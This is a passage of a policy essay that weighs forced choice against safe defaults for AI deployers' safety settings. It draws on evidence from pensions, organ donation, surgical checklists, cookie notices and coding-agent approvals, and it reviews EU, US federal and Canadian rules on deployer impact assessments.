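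The model also assumes that people who choose will choose correctly. Carroll and colleagues recognise that this assumption often fails for investments, where professional planners tend to do better than ordinary households. They therefore suggest making employees choose how much to save while a default decides where the money goes. The same division would suit the insurer, which knows how large a mistaken payment it can afford and so should set the payment limit. Microsoft probably knows more about how attackers hide instructions in emails, so the filter for those instructions should be on by default.

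### Making deployers reveal what they know

The pension planner never learns what each employee needs. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that lawmakers can sometimes choose a default in contract law that makes people disclose this kind of information.

When a contract leaves something out, courts fill the gap with a default term. *Contract Law*, an encyclopedia entry on contract theory, distinguishes two kinds of default. Majoritarian defaults are terms that most parties would be happy to leave in place. Penalty defaults, also called information-forcing defaults, are terms that lawmakers expect the parties to replace with their own.

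American sales law, for example, lets a court supply a reasonable price if a contract leaves it out. If the contract leaves out the quantity, the court generally won't enforce it, so the default quantity is in effect zero. Since nobody signs a contract to buy nothing, this default pushes the parties to state a quantity, which they can do far more easily than a court can reconstruct it afterwards.

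Ayres and Gertner gave a similar account of *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to an engineer. The court refused to award the mill's lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect them. A miller with an unusual amount to lose therefore has to tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

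A system that won't run until someone makes the choice is also a penalty default. The insurer knows that its agent will pay claims, but the developer may not. The insurer has little reason to volunteer this, particularly if doing so could bring a higher price or closer checks. If the payment tool stays off until someone sets a limit, the insurer has to reveal that the agent handles money and roughly how much it can spend unsupervised. With a safe default, the developer would learn this only about deployers that changed the setting.

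The case for penalty defaults has weakened somewhat since 1989. In a later comment, *Majoritarian Defaults*, Ayres and Gertner accepted legal scholar Barry Adler's criticism that penalty defaults separate different types of parties in fewer cases than first thought. Lawmakers will find it hard to identify those cases. The same problem applies to AI, because a choice is informative only if different deployers choose differently. If a careful insurer and a reckless one both require approval above $1,000, the developer can't tell them apart. The developer also learns nothing if none of its staff read the answers.

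The same comment offers other reasons for choosing a default that suits only a minority. One, which supports setting a safe default, is that some parties lose much more than others when they fail to replace a term that doesn't suit them. By that reasoning, requiring approval for every payment could be the right default even if most deployers don't need it, provided that the few who do would suffer very large losses without it.

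### Counting the costs

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has written more than almost anyone on when to ask people to choose. The answer depends largely on the costs of decisions and the costs of errors, according to Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*. A simple inequality shows how these trade off. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from Sunstein or the pension model. Forced choice costs less than a default when

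c + eL < msL

Requiring a choice is better on average than setting a default when c + eL < msL. Here c is the burden of making the choice, L is the loss from a wrong setting, and e is the share of deployers that choose wrongly when they have to choose. The share that the default doesn't suit is m, and s is the share of those that never change it. When a choice is required, every deployer bears c and some also suffer L. With a default, the only deployers that suffer L are those that it doesn't suit and that never change it.

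Suppose c = 5, L = 100, m = 0.3 and s = 0.8. The average loss per deployer under the default is 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24. Under forced choice, it is 5 + 10 = 15 if one deployer in ten chooses wrongly, which is clearly better, but 5 + 25 = 30 if one in four does, which is worse. The two options are equal when e, the share of deployers who choose wrongly, is 0.19.

The result with e at 0.25 may seem odd, since the default is wrong for 30% of deployers and the choosers are wrong only 25% of the time. But a fifth of the deployers that the default doesn't suit will fix it themselves, and the others never have to spend anything on choosing. (Those that fix it do spend some time. If that also costs 5, it adds only 0.3 to the default's average.)

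Nobody has measured these quantities for AI deployers, so the numbers can't settle whether to require a choice or set a default. They do show that a supporter of forced choice needs more evidence than a finding that people tend to keep defaults. It would help to know how often deployers choose wrongly.

Sunstein's work gives some idea of when e and c will be high. In *Active Choosing or Default Rules?*, Sunstein (2014) argues that the case for a default is strong in complex, difficult and unfamiliar areas, where choosing can be burdensome and people may make harmful mistakes. Active choosing looks better where people understand the subject and their situations vary. *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, a Regulatory Review report on one of Sunstein's seminars, gives distrust of whoever sets the default as another reason to let people choose. A deployer might well distrust a supplier that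 earns more when its agents run with fewer interruptions.

### Choosing not to choose

People often know they lack the knowledge to choose well and would like someone else to decide. Sunstein argues that forcing them to choose anyway is itself paternalistic, although supporters of required choice tend to present it as the alternative to paternalism. He prefers asking people to choose but letting them take a default instead. By 2017 he leaned toward defaults, as the title of his article *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)* shows, but he still thought the answer depended on costs and benefits.

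The same complaint arises over organ donation, where some writers propose making everyone decide whether to donate. *Nudging to donate organs* grants that this is coercive, but still favours it over opt-in and opt-out systems if the aim is to respect people's own judgement. An insurer has a weaker claim to be left alone than a person thinking about her own death, because it is a business about to give software access to its bank account and it can hire an adviser.

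A sensible rule could still adopt Sunstein's solution by listing "use the supplier's recommended settings" as one option on the setup screen, without preselecting it. Choosing would then take a small deployer very little effort, and the record would show that it had relied on the supplier. But if nearly everyone picked that option, requiring a choice would amount to setting a safe default and adding a click.

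CISA makes a more practical case for safe defaults, arguing that the complexity of security settings "should not be a customer problem". IT staff are often overloaded, and small organisations lack money and expertise. Manufacturers have tended to ship products with weak settings and publish a hardening guide, with instructions for making the product safer. CISA notes that customers may struggle to find or follow these guides, and that some guides don't work even when followed faithfully. It is wasteful for millions of customers to repeat work that a few manufacturers could do once.

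The CISA guidance described in Inside Privacy's *CISA Publishes International Guidance on Implementing Security by Design* explicitly applies to makers of AI systems. Instead of requiring a choice, manufacturers would ship the product in its hardened state and publish what the article describes as "loosening guides", which explain what a customer may relax and what risk follows. The product would also keep warning administrators about an unsafe setting, as a car chimes when a driver is unbelted. This is the main rival to forced choice because it also tries to get the attention of anyone who weakens a protection, but without interrupting everyone else.

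The argument for a safe default is strongest where all customers face the same threat. No deployer wants strangers to give its agent orders, so Microsoft could block that by default for everyone. The argument is weaker for the payment limit, because the right limit depends on the insurer's business. CISA seems to accept that needs vary, since it suggests templates that preset many options to match an organisation's risk tolerance. A developer could offer three such templates and require the deployer to pick one. The deployer would still have to choose, but this would take much less work than going through dozens of switches.

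Safe defaults have another advantage, which the inequality leaves out because it uses the same L on both sides. A safe default mostly errs by being too strict, which takes up the insurer's staff time and slows payments. A wrong choice may be too lax, which could cost the insurer much more. Suppose an overly strict setting costs 50, an overly lax one costs 100, and every wrong choice is too lax. With one deployer in ten choosing wrongly, forced choice still costs 15, but the default now costs only 0.3 × 0.8 × 50 = 12. If an overly strict setting cost only 20, the default would cost 4.8, and forced choice would cost more even if nobody chose wrongly.

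### Harm to people who had no say

All this assumes that a deployer with enough information will choose well, but it may not, because some of the harm can fall on other people. An insurer loses its own money when it overpays a claim, so it has good reason to think about the payment limit. It has less reason to think about preventing a letter that gives one customer's address to another, because the harm falls mostly on the customer whose address was disclosed.

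Suppose a filter that catches such letters costs the insurer $10 per thousand letters, saves it $4 in complaints, and spares customers $20 worth of harm. The filter is worth having, because it prevents $24 of harm for $10. But an insurer that considers only its own finances will turn it off, and careful thought will make it more certain that it should. If most insurers face similar figures, most will choose wrongly from the public's point of view, and e could be close to 1.

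The option of a safe default is the strongest objection to forced choice. We can't answer it with the pension model, which counts only the chooser's own losses. Carroll and colleagues note that a planner with a social goal, such as more organ donors, might prefer a default that pushes people towards it. A safe default would protect some insurance customers, because some insurers that could save money by turning the filter off would never get round to it. This procrastination, which hurts employees in the pension model, would help outsiders here. Forced choice removes that protection by bringing the saving to every insurer's attention.

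The reply is to require a minimum level for any setting that mainly protects outsiders. The insurer could then choose how strict the address filter should be, but could not turn it off. Making deployers pay for the harm would also help, though only if victims can discover what happened and prove it. Lawmakers must know enough to set the minimum, however, and one that suits a car insurer may be too low for a hospital.

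Forced choice adds nothing for settings that the floor fully decides. If every deployer must log every payment, there is no point in asking them about logging. Where deployers still have room to choose, a floor can make forced choice more attractive because it limits the damage from bad choices. In the example with a burdensome strict default, suppose the floor cuts the loss from an overly lax choice from 100 to 40. The expected loss from forced choice is then 5 + 4 = 9, compared with 12 for the default, whereas without the floor the default had the lower expected loss.

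A compulsory choice therefore makes sense for fairly few settings. The deployer has to know something that the supplier doesn't, deployers' needs must vary widely, and a strict default must cause enough problems to be worth avoiding. For the insurer, the payment limit probably qualifies and the list of websites the agent can visit might too, but the filter for hidden instructions should be on by default.

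## Do people choose better when they are made to choose?

People who are made to choose usually do, but there is much less evidence that they choose well or that anyone is safer as a result. No published trial appears to have compared AI deployers who were forced to choose safety settings with deployers who were given a default. The closest evidence comes from pension enrolment, organ-donor registration, surgery, cookie notices and the approval prompts of coding agents.

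These studies measure different outcomes. If the insurer has to set a payment limit, someone there will probably enter a number. That number may not suit the business, and even a suitable limit may not lead to fewer bad payments. A study that counts completed forms provides little evidence about whether the choices were suitable or improved results.

### The pension form

As well as modeling procrastination, Carroll and colleagues studied a large American financial firm. Until November 1997, the firm gave new full-time employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its 401(k) retirement savings plan. It then switched to a telephone system, and new employees who wanted to join had to call a free number. The firm made the change for convenience, so the researchers could treat it as a natural experiment.

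The study compared 2,231 people hired in the first seven months of 1997, who had to return the form, with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998, who had to call to enrol. After three months, 69% of the form group had joined the plan, compared with 41% of the telephone group. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The telephone group took 30 months to reach the form group's three-month enrolment rate, so the form mostly made people join sooner.

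Some signs suggest that the choices suited the people who made them. Employees who had to decide at once picked savings rates similar, on average, to those the telephone group had reached after 30 months. They were also no more likely to stop contributing later, but hardly anyone in either group stopped. This may only show that people stick with what they have. After the researchers accounted for salary, age, sex and marital status, savings rates varied less within the form group than within the telephone group. That could mean the deadline didn't make people choose haphazardly. As the researchers acknowledge, it could also mean that people gave less thought to their own circumstances.

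The firm switched from paper forms to telephone enrolment at the same time as it stopped requiring an answer, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the two changes. Employees with the form also believed that they would have to wait until January if they didn't join at once, but this can't explain a gap that lasted well beyond a year. In 1997 the firm added loans and more investment funds to the plan, which should have raised enrolment in the telephone group. Carroll and colleagues say that the enrolment figures alone can't show whether employees ended up better off. Joining was probably a good deal for most of them, because the firm added at least 50 cents to each dollar they saved, up to a limit.

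Nothing forced employees to return the form. The firm left anyone who ignored it out of the plan, although it didn't publicise this, and only 5% of employees failed to return it. The researchers credit the reminders from human resources and the packet the form came in, which also included legally required tax and employment forms. A deployer might likewise answer a safety question that arrived with paperwork it had to complete anyway, even if the supplier's software would run without an answer.

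Carroll and colleagues cite research in which automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees by more than 50 percentage points, compared with 28 in their own study, where employees had to choose. But about three quarters of the people enrolled automatically kept both the default savings rate and the default investments at first.

Simplifying the choice also worked well. Some companies sent employees who hadn't joined the savings plan a postcard to sign and return, with a savings rate and investments already filled in. Others let employees pick a savings rate online and invested the money in a preset mix. These schemes raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points without compelling anyone, which supports offering deployers a few ready-made templates.

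### Yes or no to organ donation

Pension savers mostly benefit from their own decisions, whereas organ donors' decisions benefit other people. In an early experiment on organ donation, a forced choice appeared very effective. Johnson and Goldstein asked 100 people to imagine deciding whether to become donors, and 79% of those who had to answer yes or no said they would, compared with 42% of those who could opt in. California and New York later passed laws to put a yes-or-no question on driving-licence forms.

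In *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, Kessler and Roth (2025) linked their software to the Massachusetts donor registry so that 1,043 residents could actually join or leave it during the experiment. Some participants saw a box to tick and could click "continue" without ticking it. Others saw two buttons and had to pick one before they could continue.

Among the 377 people who weren't already donors, those who had to answer were 2 to 4 percentage points less likely to register, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a rise of a few points, but it rules out a rise close to the 37 points found in the hypothetical version.

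Kessler and Roth then compared three states that had changed their question with 39 that had not switched. California switched to the yes-or-no question in 2011 and New York in 2013, while Hawaii dropped it in 2014. The yes-or-no question lowered registration by an estimated 0.1 points, with a margin of error of a little over 2 points. The comparison is imperfect because registration in New York and Hawaii may already have been following a different trend from other states. New York's new form also let people tick "skip this question" instead of "no", so it wasn't quite a forced choice.

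Requiring a choice seemed to matter a lot for pensions but little in Massachusetts. One likely reason is that everyone in Massachusetts saw the question and could answer it on the spot, whichever version they got, while the employees with the telephone number were never asked to decide at a particular moment. The pension form may have worked more because it set a time for deciding than because it had no default.

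Another result from Massachusetts fits this explanation. About 27% of non-donors joined when Kessler and Roth asked them, although all of them had passed up the chance when they got their licence or identity card. Fewer than 1% of existing donors left. Some participants may have wanted to please the researchers, but the rates were almost the same online as in the laboratory.

If this is right, a supplier could get much of the benefit of a forced choice by showing the insurer the payment setting during setup, with the strict option already selected, and letting the insurer accept or change it. A later email about the setting would probably have less effect, since the reminder about savings that employees got from the pension survey described earlier had no visible effect on enrolment.

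The yes-or-no question may have served the people who answered it even though the registration rate stayed flat. The states wanted more donors, but someone who objects to donation and says "no" has chosen well. A clear refusal also seems to carry more weight than silence. Kessler and Roth asked 803 people online whether a family should donate the organs of a relative who had not registered. 38% said yes when the relative had left a box unticked, compared with 27% when the relative had selected "no". The cases were imaginary, and such cases had already misled people about this subject, but the difference is plausible because an empty box isn't necessarily a refusal.

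The same effect might occur at the insurer. Staff may feel free to tighten the payment setting if they discover that nobody looked at it, but may hesitate if a director selected "no human approval".

Kessler and Roth also cite a broader comparison of nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in studies published in academic journals and 1.4 percentage points in trials by the two largest American nudge units. Estimates of how a forced choice would affect AI deployers should come from decisions they actually make, because a survey asking companies how they would respond could be badly wrong.

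### Surgical checklists

A deployment decision usually involves several people in an organisation, and the harm can fall on someone outside it. Surgery resembles this more than filling in a pension form does. A surgical checklist makes the team stop at set points and confirm that it has taken basic precautions. The staff aren't choosing between settings, so checklists are better evidence about compulsory pauses than about forced choices. But researchers have counted deaths before and after hospitals adopted checklists, which nobody has done for the other examples.

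In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) describe introducing a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. Surgical teams went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. For example, they checked the patient's identity and whether antibiotics had been given on time, and they counted the sponges and needles at the end.

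The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients for whom staff completed all six tracked precautions rose from 34% to 57%, so even in the successful trial, staff missed at least one precaution for more than four in ten patients.

Ontario tried checklists on a much larger scale. From July 2010 its health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used them. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared about 109,000 operations done before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with about 106,000 done afterwards. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a fall that wasn't statistically significant, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. The results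 are compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving seen in the eight hospitals.

Neither study had a control group. Some of the improvement Haynes and colleagues measured may have had causes other than the checklist, and the staff knew that researchers were watching them. Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which can miss complications but are unlikely to miss many deaths. Surgery also tends to get safer over time, which should have made Ontario's checklists look more effective than they were.

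The patients differed as well. About 60% of those in Ontario went home the same day, compared with roughly 10% in the eight hospitals, so Ontario had fewer deaths to prevent. This can't be the whole explanation, because the death rate among patients who stayed in hospital also didn't fall significantly (1.71% before the change and 1.58% after it).

How the hospitals introduced the list may matter more. Haynes and colleagues required each hospital to have a local leader and the support of its management. They worked in one to four operating rooms per hospital, helped to train staff and visited every site. Ontario's ministry required no formal team training before public reporting began, but nearly all of the province's hospitals ran some kind of programme to introduce the list, so a little training evidently isn't enough.

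Urbach and colleagues compared early and late adopters of the checklist to see whether hospitals that adopt it under pressure use it grudgingly, and found no substantial difference. This is some evidence that the mandate itself was not to blame.

### Ticked boxes and missing steps

Another possibility is that Ontario's surgical teams often ticked the boxes without doing what was on the list. Hospitals in the province reported using checklists in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted figures like these in an editorial published alongside the Ontario results, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

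*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of 45 gynaecological operations in one operating room at a different hospital with the patients' electronic records. The records showed 89% of checklist items as completed, but the video showed that staff completed 47%. On average, about three quarters of the people in the room stopped what they were doing for the checklist. The study covered one room and one specialty, so Ontario's figures may have been more accurate, but it shows that a record can be almost complete when about half the work hasn't been done.

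Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital that made checklists mandatory but fully completed them in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell sharply for patients whose checklists were complete and didn't fall for the others. We can't credit the checklist with all of that difference, because a team trying to save someone who is bleeding heavily may skip the form, and that patient is more likely to die anyway.

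Checklist use can also fade quickly. At the hospital in *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital*, staff filled in a checklist for 89% of operations under general anaesthetic in May 2012, soon after their training, but for 18% by November. Haynes and colleagues started collecting their results in the first week of checklist use and aimed to finish within three months, so their study can't show whether the eight hospitals kept using the checklist.

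Supporters of checklists have come to accept much of this. In an abstract in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, including several of the people behind the original trial, acknowledged "uneven results" when whole populations adopt the list. They argued that surgical teams must change their behaviour, and built a twelve-part programme to help hospital teams in South Carolina do so. The AI equivalent would be a supplier that helps the insurer work out a sensible payment limit, which would cost much more than adding a compulsory field to a form.

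### Cookie notices and agent approvals

Surgeons have time set aside for the checklist, but people meet cookie notices while they are trying to do something else, and the layout of the notice strongly influences their answers. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) showed different consent notices to 40 people as they browsed the web. Removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed controls on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 percentage points.

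The study also compared banners, which people can ignore, with barriers that block the page until the visitor responds. The format made no detectable difference to how many people consented. The sample was small, at forty people, but the result resembles the one for organ donation, where requiring an answer didn't change what people said.

An AI supplier's setup screen can push deployers toward one option even if none is preselected. If "no approval needed" is a large button and the payment limits are behind a link marked "advanced", most deployers will probably press the button. A rule would have to cover layout as well as defaults.

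The only direct evidence about AI here comes from coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks its user before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these prompts. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

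A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 95% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 95% of them. The rate doesn't measure how many harmful commands get through, which is what matters. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, so some of them had probably stopped checking each step and started watching the work as a whole. Anthropic is measuring its own product, so the figures need an outside check.

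Even so, the insurer shouldn't count on a claims handler who has to approve every payment. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 payments a day and 20 of them are above $5,000. A handler who sees only those 20 has time to read the claims, but one who sees all 1,000 has less than half a minute for each in an eight-hour day, and nearly all of them will be fine. So a payment limit chosen once, with some care, could easily protect the insurer better than requiring approval for every payment.

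### When compulsion is likely to help

| Example | How often people had to act | Who bore most of the consequences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension form | Once | The person choosing | Many more people enrolled early |
| Organ-donor question | When getting or renewing a licence | People waiting for transplants | No detectable rise in registration |
| Checklist in eight hospitals | At every operation | The patient | Deaths and complications fell |
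| Checklist in Ontario | At every operation | The patient | No significant fall in either |
| Cookie notice | On many websites | The person choosing | Layout changed the answers |
| Coding-agent prompts | Many times in a session | The user or their employer | Users approved nearly everything |

These examples differ in too many ways to show which condition caused which result. Most conditions favoured a good choice on the pension form. Employees answered once, had their own money at stake, and had some idea how much they could afford to save. The insurer's choice of a payment limit is similar, and the insurer would rarely need to change the limit.

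Repetition seems to be a problem, but it doesn't always make a required step useless, since staff in the eight hospitals went through the checklist at every operation. However, they had a committed local leader and researchers checking on them, and few deployers will have either. It would be sensible to require a new choice when the agent gets a new tool or a new kind of work, rather than every week.

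People's choices also depend on how well they understand the options, and information can improve that understanding. In part of the Massachusetts experiment, Kessler and Roth showed some people a list of the organs a donor could give. Those people were about 12 percentage points more likely to register, although the result was only borderline significant. On a setup screen, the equivalent might be a line showing the insurer how much the agent could pay out overnight under each option.

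The evidence is weakest on whether a forced choice protects outsiders. The eight-hospital study is the only one of these in which a compulsory step coincided with less harm to other people, and its checklist settled the important decisions in advance. For example, it required the team to count the sponges, with no option to count only a sample or skip the count. If that study supports anything for AI, it supports a fixed mandate with a step to confirm that someone has carried it out. That adds to the case for a floor under settings such as the address filter.

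Developers could fill much of this gap. A developer could randomly give half of its new business customers a forced choice and the other half a safe default, then ask outside reviewers who know each business to judge whether the settings suit it. With 300 deployers in the forced-choice group, the developer could estimate the share choosing wrongly to within about 5 percentage points, which is accurate enough to distinguish the one-in-ten and one-in-four error rates in the earlier example.

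Measuring harm would take a much bigger trial. If 1% of deployers had a serious incident each year and a forced choice halved that, a trial would need about 4,700 deployers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The largest suppliers have enough customers to run such a trial, but a regulator would probably have to make them share the results.

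## Which laws already make deployers decide and record before use?

The European Union, the US government and Canada all require some deployers to write down how they will use an AI system before they start using it. None of these rules requires the supplier to withhold the system until the deployer has done so. The required records mostly cover the system's purpose and the people it might harm, with little about its settings.

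Most private businesses face no such duty. The European rules don't apply until December 2027, and they cover only certain uses. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have covered many ordinary companies, but repealed it before it took effect. The newer laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) apply to developers, not to companies like the insurer.

### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems for listed uses in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

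Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that explain the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight arrangements. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can stop it or override its output. The provider can build in the oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer to implement.

Article 26 requires every organisation that deploys a high-risk system to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The deployer can organise its own staff as it likes, but the provider specifies the oversight measures. An employer that buys software to sort job applications therefore has to decide who will supervise the software, but doesn't have to record why it chose one setting over another.

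The closest thing to a configuration record is the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the deployer must complete it before first using the system. The assessment must describe the process the system will be part of, how long and how often the system will run, which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific risks to them. It must also explain how human oversight will work and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

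Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must do this for every use on the high-risk list except critical infrastructure. Other private deployers must do it for only two kinds of use, which the law firm Freshfields describes as judging people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance.

A health insurer that used AI to set premiums would need an assessment, but it could probably give its claims agent the power to pay claims without one. That makes some sense in a law about fundamental rights, because an unfair premium hurts the customer, while an overpaid claim mostly hurts the insurer. But it makes the law's list of covered uses a poor guide to which agents need a payment limit.

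Even where Article 27 applies, only the part on human oversight overlaps much with a safety configuration. The deployer doesn't have to list the agent's tools, the websites it can reach or its filters, or name the person who chose them. In similar cases, it can reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one the provider has already done. This saves a small deployer a lot of work, but could also leave it with a document that nobody there has thought about.

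The deployer then sends its results to the national regulator, using a template that the EU's AI Office has to produce. It doesn't need the regulator's approval or have to wait for a reply. The deployer must update any part of the assessment that it considers out of date. A new tool would therefore lead to an update only if someone at the deployer noticed that it made the assessment out of date.

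As adopted in 2024, the Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for deployers that breach Article 26. Those fines don't cover Article 27, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley reports entered into force on 27 July. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Article 27 covers only stand-alone systems, so the first compulsory assessments are due in December 2027.

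### US federal agencies

American federal agencies already have to produce something closer to a signed configuration record when they use "high-impact" AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees these agencies, set out the requirements in *Memo 25-21* (M-25-21) in April 2025. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, someone's rights, safety, or access to insurance or a job. If a federal agency used the claims agent to decide who received benefits, M-25-21 would probably apply.

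Before deployment, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects real use. If it can't see the supplier's code or data, it can send the system queries and check the answers. It must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and when the agency will reassess it. Someone at the agency who had no part in developing the system reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who decides whether to accept the risk, and that official signs.

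An AI rule for businesses could usefully copy this order of steps, which has no equivalent in Article 27. The person signing has already seen any objections, so they can't easily claim later that nobody raised them.

However, the official accepts the risk of the use as a whole and doesn't choose individual settings. M-25-21 requires suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe, but it lets the agency decide what these should be. An official could therefore sign off on the claims agent without seeing its payment limit.

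An agency's chief AI officer can also waive some requirements in writing if meeting them would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary, and recertify the waiver every year. A forced choice would require reasons from every deployer, whereas M-25-21 requires this extra justification only from agencies that want less protection. This means less work for the other agencies and resembles Microsoft's arrangement for switching off its main filters.

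Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. This exemption goes further than letting the insurer test its agent with dummy claims, because a pilot can involve real members of the public. OMB asks agencies to let those people opt out, but only "when possible".

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using any system that didn't comply. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the nine compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short.

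Other agencies did less. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and monitoring was still in development. The system apparently kept running anyway. Five large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using systems that don't comply, but it relies on the agencies themselves to switch them off.

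Some agencies reclassified high-impact systems as not high-impact, which removed the requirements altogether. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot products, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These changes may well have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But they show that whether the requirements apply depends heavily on the definition of a covered system, which the agencies applied to their own systems.

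The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, has since encouraged a narrow reading of that definition. In August 2026 it advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasons that the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the decision if an official independently checks the supporting data and the reasoning before adopting that output. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool that summarises candidates and recommends some will still strongly influence who gets the job.

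MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that OPM requires agencies to treat a use of AI as high-impact if officials simply ratify the AI's output. An official must also document any finding that a use is not high-impact and send it to the chief AI officer. Before anyone uses the system, the agency therefore has to predict how carefully its staff will review the output. The approval rates for coding agents suggest that such predictions could be too optimistic.

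M-25-21 appears to remain in force. Besides OPM, the Department of Homeland Security relied on it in a revised AI policy reported in October 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the department's own policy, including its bans on certain uses. The officer must record the reasons and can't waive government-wide rules, including OMB's.

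Another federal rule, OMB's M-26-04, deals with settings more directly, though for a different purpose. OMB issued it in December 2025 to tell agencies to buy language models that are truthful and politically neutral. A company that resells someone else's model may have to disclose the controls it has added, including "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. This disclosure would include much of what a configuration record would contain, but it describes the seller's setup, and the agency buying the system still doesn't have to choose any settings.

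### Canada's scoring system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* and publish the results before putting an automated decision system into production. The tool is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the protections required depend on the score.

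The answers earn points, and the system's impact level depends on its risk score as a percentage of the maximum. Level 1 covers scores up to 25%, level 2 up to 50%, level 3 up to 75% and level 4 up to 100%. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score, which would move a project that starts at 28% from level 2 to level 1.

Such a drop reduces the requirements a project must meet. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, projects at level 2 or above need a peer review, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production. In the April 2024 version of the directive, a level 3 system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a level 4 system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.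 At both levels, a person must make the final decision.

The insurer would choose whether to have human approval, but a Canadian department answers questions about its system, and the resulting level determines the minimum it must meet. That minimum rises with the risk, so a department with a dangerous system can't simply select "no human approval".

The weakness is that the department supplies the answers. If those answers wrongly place a project at level 1, it needs no peer review, so the people most likely to notice the mistake never see it. Publishing the results helps somewhat, because outsiders can challenge them.

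One published assessment by the Government of Canada covers a machine-learning system for handling the workload of employment insurance, the public scheme for people who lose their jobs. This business is rather like the insurer's. The system's raw score of 30 points put it at level 1. The department needed no approval or peer review to run it, but still had to explain in plain language the system's role in decisions, the data it used, and the main factors behind a decision.

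Canada's directive also covers changes after launch, which SB 327 does not. It requires departments to update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that a significant modification calls for a new assessment, which can lead to new requirements. If the claims agent belonged to a Canadian department, giving it the power to issue payments would almost certainly count as a significant modification.

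### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 came closest to putting a similar duty on private companies in the United States. It would have required organisations that deployed high-risk systems to run a risk-management programme and impact assessments. The legislature spent two years trying to amend it and postponed its start to 30 June 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 Act will never take effect.

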